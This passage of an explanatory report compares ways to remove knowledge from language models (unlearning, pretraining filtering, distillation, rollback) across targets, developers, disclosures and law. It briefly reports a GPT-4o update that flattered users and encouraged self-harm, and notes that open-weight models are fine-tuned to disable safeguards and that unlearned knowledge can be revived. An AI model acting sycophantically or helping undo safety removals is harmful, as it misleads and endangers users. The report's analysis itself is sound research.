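All these targets are tiny compared with a domain. A tenth of TOFU is about 15,000 tokens, and the 50 works that Jha and colleagues removed from Llama come to roughly 24,000. The narrowest filter that O'Brien and colleagues used for biological threats removed 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents. If those were of average length, they contained about 4.7 billion tokens, nearly 200,000 times as much text as the 50 works. Trends measured between 50 and 100 songs, or between one and four people, can't reliably predict what happens at that scale. Experiments on WMDP deal with a domain, but their forget sets are only samples of it, so they can't show how damage grows with the domain's size.

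### Deletion capacity

Theorists have tried to work out how much a model can unlearn before something has to give. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, define the deletion capacity of a learning method and its matching unlearning method as

$$m^{*}=\max\left\{m:\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|U|\le m}F(w_U)-F^{*}\right]\le 0.01\right\}$$

Here *U* is a set of at most *m* deleted records, *w_U* is the model after unlearning them, *F* is its expected loss on new data, and *F*\* is the lowest loss any model of that kind could achieve. The inner maximum means an opponent chooses the most damaging records to delete. The unlearned model must also be nearly indistinguishable from one trained without those records.

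They compared two ways of achieving this with *n* training records and *d* parameters. The first uses differential privacy, which adds enough randomness during training to hide the effect of any small group of records. It can handle up to roughly *n*/√*d* deletions. The second uses a few stored statistics of the training data to correct the model for the particular records deleted, and can handle at least about *n*/*d*<sup>1/4</sup>. With a million records and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, the first method can handle 10,000 deletions and the second 100,000. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later determined exactly how many deletions the first method can handle.

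Sekhari and colleagues also prove that in some problems the capacity is always less than a fixed fraction of the data, even if the unlearning method can use all the remaining records. Their example is estimating an average. Suppose, for instance, that a model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from 1,000 tosses, 500 of which were heads. Deleting 100 heads leaves 400 out of 900, so the estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.44. If the loss is the squared error, the extra loss passes 0.01 once the estimate goes below 0.4. This happens after 167 heads are deleted, so the capacity in this case is 166.

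Retraining on the remaining tosses would give the same estimate, so the limit applies to retraining too and doesn't mark a size at which retraining becomes better. It comes from judging the model on data like the original, including the kind of data that the opponent deleted. A developer removing virology wants the model to do badly on virology, so under this definition a successful removal would count as damage.

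The formulas also rest on assumptions that language models don't meet. The records must be independent samples, but web documents contain text copied or quoted from one another. The loss must be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys for training to settle in. The proof therefore doesn't cover a language model with 8 billion parameters. Setting *d* to 8 billion in *n*/*d*<sup>1/4</sup> would give a limit of about a third of a per cent of the data, but the unknown constant could change that figure many times over.

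### When unlearning cannot beat retraining

Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Forget?*, address the comparison with retraining directly. They count the training steps that the best possible unlearning method needs to reach a given accuracy and divide by the number that retraining needs:

$$\text{complexity ratio}=\frac{T_{\text{unlearn}}(e)}{T_{\text{retrain}}(e)}$$

where *e* is the extra loss that the developer will accept. A ratio below 1 means that unlearning is cheaper. They assume a strongly convex loss and an unlearning method that has no access to the deleted data. The method starts from the finished model, trains on what remains and adds random noise to hide any trace of the deletion.

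They find three regimes, depending on the accuracy required, the strictness of the guarantee and the fraction of data to forget. In the first, adding noise is enough, and unlearning takes almost no computation. In the second, unlearning requires some training but still less computation than retraining. The upper bound on the ratio of unlearning to retraining computation in this regime grows with the square of the forgotten fraction, so going from 1 to 10 per cent raises the bound a hundredfold. In the third, no gradient-based method can do substantially better than retraining, because repairing the damage from the noise takes so much computation.

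The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the deleted data are very different from the rest, a standard method can take longer than retraining to unlearn even a single record. The paper also proposes a method that avoids this. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the Korean experiment, where unlearning was easy even though the target was very unlike the retained text. The theory requires a model that nobody could distinguish from a retrained one, while the Korean model only had to stop predicting Korean.

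*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that methods with access to only the model and the forget set cannot meet some requests exactly, however much compute they use. Gradient ascent is often used in close to this way. Suppose a model stores only the largest number in its training data. It stores 9 whether the data were 3 and 9 or 8 and 9. After a request to forget the 9, it should store 3 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the method cannot determine which case applies from the model and the request.

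Van Waerebeke and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't apply directly to most neural networks, so their boundaries can't be converted into a number of tokens. Common methods such as RMU also use the forget data, which the theory assumes is unavailable. The answer depends on the guarantee required, too. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) requires protection only against an attacker who can see what the system has stored, which makes exact unlearning more efficient for simple linear classifiers. A developer who will accept suppression needs an even weaker guarantee, and might find that unlearning takes little compute where Van Waerebeke and colleagues' theory rules this out.

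### Four targets

No published study appears to have varied the size of the target across unlearning, filtering, distillation and rollback on the same model. Maiwald and colleagues compared narrow and wide filters, and Roland and colleagues increased the number of topics in GRAM, but each tested only one or two of these methods. The choices below are therefore judgements based on combining separate experiments. They apply to a developer who has a finished 8-billion-parameter model, all its data and checkpoints, and enough money to train again.

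| Target | Closed weights | Open weights | Deciding consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred private individuals | Unlearning | Filtering | Whether outsiders already have the information |
| One publisher's books | Unlearning | Filtering | Whether the model may still know about the books |
| Dual-use virology | Unlearning | Filtering | Whether anyone can fine-tune the model |
| A whole language | Unlearning | Filtering | How easy the text is to label |

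If a 15-trillion-token corpus contains 1,000 tokens about each of 300 private individuals, the target is 0.000002 per cent of the corpus. Retraining would cost about $2 million, and new requests would probably arrive before it finished. Unlearning is the obvious choice while the weights stay private, though not a trivial one, since ten facts about each person would make 3,000 facts, three times the largest set in *ZeroUnlearn*. The developer should also check whether the model can infer a person's address from information it retains about relatives or an employer.

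Unlearning is less suitable if the weights will be published, because fine-tuning on unrelated text can bring suppressed knowledge back. Filtering works unusually well for private details. An attacker could download virology papers and train a filtered model on them, but couldn't do this with a private address that appears nowhere else. Searching the corpus for 300 names is also far easier than training a classifier, and wrongly deleting some pages about people with the same names would do little harm. Few developers would pay for a new training run on behalf of 300 people, so it may be sensible to keep the current weights private and filter the data for the next model.

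**One publisher's books.** A thousand books of 100,000 tokens each would make up less than 0.001 per cent of the corpus. The publisher can supply the text, so the books are easy to identify, but quotations from them are scattered widely. If the weights are closed and the aim is to stop the model from reciting the books, unlearning can achieve that. In Jha and colleagues' tests on three models, the unlearning method UNDIAL removed every recitable passage from the requested works and left average general ability unchanged. A developer who was going to distil the model anyway may need to do little else, since the student model in Borkar and colleagues' experiment inherited very little of the text its teacher had memorised verbatim.

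For open weights, filtering out copies and long quotations is safer, because ordinary fine-tuning could revive passages that unlearning had suppressed. Deliberate attacks matter less, since anyone who has the book to train on doesn't need to extract it. Filtering may still leave some recitation. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which models completed passages even though exact matches had been removed from the training data. The choice becomes much harder if the publisher wants the model to know nothing about the books. The developer would then also have to remove reviews, summaries and fan pages, most of which the publisher doesn't own, and would lose knowledge of literature that it wants the model to keep.

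Dual-use virology has no list of items to count, its share of the corpus depends on where the developer draws the boundary, and it overlaps heavily with medicine and biology. The overlap does little to settle the choice of method, because it causes losses under every method. The choice depends mostly on whether outsiders can train the model. If they can't, unlearning takes less compute than filtering and suppresses the knowledge about as well. A developer who wants to serve approved virologists can keep the original model for them or build a removable module into the next one.

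If the weights are open, filtering is better because its effect lasts longer under fine-tuning, especially with DETER's gradient ascent steps. Anyone with suitable data can still undo it with little compute. A developer who already planned to distil could instead apply unlearning to the teacher model first, but the evidence for that comes from much smaller models and easier targets.

**A whole language** can be a larger target than the others by token count and still be one of the easiest to separate. Software can identify the language of most documents with little compute, and the words differ from those the model should keep. The ideas expressed in those words are harder to separate. When Lizzo and Heck made models forget facts in one language, most methods left the same facts available in others. Their analysis of the weights suggests that some of a model's knowledge is shared by all its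 languages and some is specific to each one. Removing the shared part damaged every language, while removing a language-specific part affected mainly that language. A developer who wants the model to stop using Korean, but still know about Korea, should target the part specific to Korean.

With closed weights, unlearning from a sample is enough, even if the language makes up more than one-seventh of the corpus, the point at which retraining would take less compute than unlearning on all the text in that language. With open weights, filtering is the better choice. The labels are easy to produce, and the training time saved can go to other languages. Some of the language will remain in names, quotations and mixed-language pages. Anyone can also find enough text to teach the model the language again, so no method can keep it out for long. If the developer wants to sell versions with and without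 the language, a removable module would avoid a second training run.

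## Which developers and deployers can use which route?

A company that trained its own model usually still has the training corpus and some checkpoints, and may be able to pay for another training run. Most organisations that use language models have far fewer of these resources, because they downloaded a model that another company trained or pay to send prompts to one on that company's machines.

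### What each route requires

| Route | Control of the weights | Text | Computing | Permission, if somebody else made the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Yes | A forget set and a retain set | Little | To modify it |
| Pretraining filtering | Not of the old model | The whole corpus | A full training run | None |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Yes, to unlearn the teacher | A large general corpus, mostly without labels | About a full training run | To modify and distil it |
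| Rollback | Yes, including a checkpoint from before the domain came in | Everything the model saw after that checkpoint | The share of the run to repeat | To modify it |
| Removable module | Not of the old model | The whole corpus, partly labelled | A full training run | None |

Unlearning is the only route that needs neither the original data nor a large budget, so it is the usual choice for anyone who didn't train the model. Distillation needs a lot of text, but it doesn't have to be the original corpus, because the teacher model can make predictions for any text. For example, Lee, Foote and colleagues used substitute text to distill Google's Gemma.

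### Laboratories that keep their weights private

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can use every route on its own models and correct mistakes after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If testers found that a model could help with dangerous virology, its developer could withdraw it, unlearn the domain again or tighten the filters on its outputs. The developer could also check customers' identities and watch for misuse.

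These alternatives weaken the case for filtering the corpus. Chen and colleagues reported encouraging results from filtering at Anthropic, but the company later decided not to rely on it for chemical and biological weapons, according to an employee who works on its safeguards. Narrow filters had little effect on the models' abilities, and broad ones would have removed much useful chemistry and biology. The company also expected models to increasingly look up what they didn't know. It relies instead on classifiers that check prompts and responses, which it can update when somebody finds a way round them.

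The employee gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how good the filters were or whether Anthropic tried replacing the deleted text with harmless biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The reasoning also depends on the company keeping control of the model, because the classifiers would offer no protection if somebody stole the weights.

### Developers who publish their weights

An open-weight developer starts with the same corpus, checkpoints and computing, but has to choose a route before release. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can copy them, alter them and run them on their own machines. The developer can publish a better version or take down the download page, but neither changes existing copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after releasing these models. Casper and colleagues put downloads of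 the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, at more than 3 million a month.

Users can run an open-weight model without any filter that comes with it, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer therefore has to remove the domain from the weights themselves, in a way that survives further training, which favours pretraining filtering over unlearning.

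Retraining an existing model on filtered data would also be expensive. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Repeating that run would cost about $8 million at the $4 per processor-hour used in the earlier estimates.

Casper and colleagues suggest a staged release, in which the developer offers partial access first so that it can look for unexpected uses and change its safeguards before publishing the weights. During this period, the developer could also invite outside teams to try to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning. It should also check what else it plans to publish. If it unlearned virology from the finished model but released earlier checkpoints for researchers, anyone could get the virology knowledge from those.

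### Companies that build on someone else's model

A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it can change the weights but rarely has the original corpus or the early checkpoints. If the unwanted domain came from the company's own fine-tuning data, such as confidential laboratory reports, removal is easy because the downloaded model is a clean checkpoint that the company can fine-tune again without the reports. If the domain came from the original pretraining, the company is largely limited to unlearning.

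Even unlearning can be difficult with the largest models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 40 80-gigabyte H100 processors, and training would need more. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the usual rule of six per active parameter per token. That is 13 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter example needed. A company that wanted to distil an unlearned version at full scale would need a budget like DeepSeek's.

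The company could instead distil the model into a much smaller student, or start from a different model whose developer had already filtered out the domain. If it serves the model to customers without giving them the weights, unlearning combined with a filter on prompts and outputs may be enough. OpenAI tells companies that deploy gpt-oss that they may need to add safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. One ready-made filter is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, which accepts text and images, supports 12 languages, and rates the safety of both the user's message and the model's response. A general filter may not recognise dual-use virology, so the company should test it on that subject.

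### Customers who reach a model through an interface

A business that only sends prompts to a hosted model can't use any of these routes. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on examples, which could teach it to decline virology questions, but the provider decides what kind of training to allow. The business can still keep the domain away from its own users in several ways:

- It can filter what users type and what the model returns. Its users can't turn the filter off, because they reach the model only through the business's own product.
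- It can limit the model's tools, for example by blocking searches of virology databases.
- It can ask the provider for a version without the domain, which is easy to supply if the model has removable modules.
- It can change supplier, or move to an open-weight model and unlearn the domain itself.

Changing supplier only helps if the business can find out what knowledge the new model lacks. Developers publish so little about this that the business would have to run its own tests, such as WMDP's questions and some harder ones written by an expert.

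### Academic groups

University researchers can use every route on small models, and can also afford to train an oracle at that size. Their main limit is computing power. EleutherAI's article on the work of O'Brien and colleagues gives the cost and effort of pretraining as one reason few researchers outside companies had studied filtering.

Published checkpoints reduce the cost considerably. For less than $6,000, a group could take one of the filtered checkpoints that O'Brien and colleagues released from the end of pretraining and put it through unfiltered mid-training, to see how much knowledge of the domain a late batch of papers restores. However, the result would be for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and only a large developer could repeat the experiment on a leading model.

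### What developers report filtering

OpenAI gives one of the clearer accounts of filtering a hazardous domain. For gpt-oss, it reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material, focusing especially on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Neither account states how much text the filters removed or compares the model with an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case of ineffective filtering, but note that such missing details make it hard to compare developers.

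Halving a dataset is also a weaker measure than filtering it, because the model still trains on the remaining half, and the halved datasets contained ordinary biology as well as any dangerous material.

OpenAI, which keeps GPT-5's weights private, says it filters the model's training data to reduce personal information and uses safety classifiers to keep out harmful or sensitive content. The only example it gives of such content is sexual material involving minors.

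Google describes the data filtering for its open-weight Gemma models in broader terms. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful outputs less likely. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing certain personal information and other sensitive data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which EU law requires, says that processing Gemma 4's data "may also involve" filtering out irrelevant or harmful content, such as pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

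Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers removal in one sentence, which lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as measures against illegal content but does not give the amount of data removed. Chen and colleagues' article is still the company's most detailed public account of filtering, but their experiment used a medium-sized research model, and they do not say whether any Claude model uses the filter.

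Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes removing websites from the training data if they contained adult content or a lot of personal information, or were ranked as harmful under Meta's own safety standards. The removed sites could include some weapons material, but this filtering is much narrower than removing a scientific field.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they excluded. Evo 2's developers left out the viruses that infect animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences, and sequences from organisms and toxins on a US government control list, from the training data for its protein model ESM3-open. Genetic databases already label their entries by species, so selecting all the viruses in one is much easier than finding all the virology on the web.

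Leading Chinese developers also report filtering, mostly for other purposes. DeepSeek says the material it removes from raw data includes hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and content that possibly infringes copyright. The only exclusions described in the V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) are of personal and other sensitive information. Neither document mentions knowledge of weapons or dangerous biology.

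Alibaba may be better placed to filter a domain. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes labelling more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety, and using the labels to choose the training mixture. If the labels are fine enough, Alibaba could use them to remove dual-use virology from its next corpus with little extra work. The report's account of the data does not give an amount removed for safety.

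China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 proposes excluding sensitive training data in fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A separate national standard covers the safety of training data in general. According to CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the draft, safety in that standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A Chinese developer could therefore filter its corpus heavily for safety in this sense without removing any virology.

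### How little the disclosures reveal

Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to enforce a rule that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries are meant to make training data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The template for the summary has a field for the removal of illegal content. Virology papers are legal, so a developer could fill in every required field without revealing whether it had filtered them out.

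Many summaries are vague even about what the template does ask for. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, objects to statements that a company "may" filter something, because readers can't tell whether it did. AIAL's later survey, *GPAI Training Transparency*, graded Claude Opus 5 and three of Meta's Muse models C for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and gave DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. By December 2026 the survey had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models, including gpt-oss, that seemed to need one but had none. The earlier assessment found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The survey also includes summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, but none from Alibaba or Moonshot.

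Companies are becoming less open about their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), their average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practice between open-weight developers and no standards that they all follow. A missing disclosure doesn't prove that a developer removed nothing, and companies may have security reasons not to publish a list of filtered terms. But they could publish the share of documents removed and the effect on a standard test without helping anyone misuse the model.

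### Permission to distil

A developer can distil its own unlearned model without anyone's permission, but a company working with someone else's model has to check whether the licence allows it. DeepSeek publishes V4's weights under the MIT License, which lets people use, alter and redistribute them with hardly any conditions, so a company could unlearn virology from V4 and distil the result. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

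Other licences restrict distillation or attach conditions to it. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models prohibited using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Google's terms for Gemma 3 treat a model distilled from Gemma as a derivative, so Google's restrictions on use also apply to the student. None of these terms prevents a company from unlearning a domain in its own copy, but the older Llama licences would have prohibited distilling that copy into a student from another family.

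OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their hosted models to develop competing ones. These terms could stop a business from training its own virology-free replacement on a hosted model's answers. The business also couldn't remove virology from the hosted model itself, so it would have to filter the answers, and the filter might miss some virology. Such terms are hard to enforce across borders. In April 2026, DW reported a White House allegation that Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies.

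### Laws that can force removal

Most legal duties to remove something from a model concern particular records rather than a field of knowledge. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require a company to erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. Exceptions apply, including for freedom of expression. The article does not prescribe a technique, and it covers a model's weights only if they contain personal data.

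The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, based partly on how likely it is that somebody could extract personal data from it. A regulator may order a company that developed a model with unlawfully processed data to erase some or all of the dataset, or the model itself. Unlearning that hides a person's address from ordinary prompts might not satisfy a regulator who knows that fine-tuning can recover the address.

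Article 17 also creates a difficulty for developers who release open weights. If a company has made personal data public and must then erase it, the company has to take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data about the request. The developer would often not know who has downloaded the model.

In the United States, section 503 of the Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. It covers a model only if the model's weights count as one or the other. European courts have disagreed on the related question of whether weights contain copies. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were reproductions, while the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the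 works. A developer facing an order under section 503 might offer to unlearn the copied works as a reasonable alternative to destroying the model, but it would have to persuade the court that the removal lasts.

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further in privacy cases. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete photos from deactivated accounts, along with the facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Because the order covered the models, unlearning the photos would not have been enough. Everalbum could only have replaced the models by training new ones without that data.

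None of these laws requires a developer to remove virology from a model. The EU's AI Act comes closer. Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include help with biological weapons, but lets them choose how. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can request further safeguards under Article 93, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that hosts its own model can comply within hours by switching it off. An open-weight developer can take down its own copy and ask other websites to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies on users' machines.
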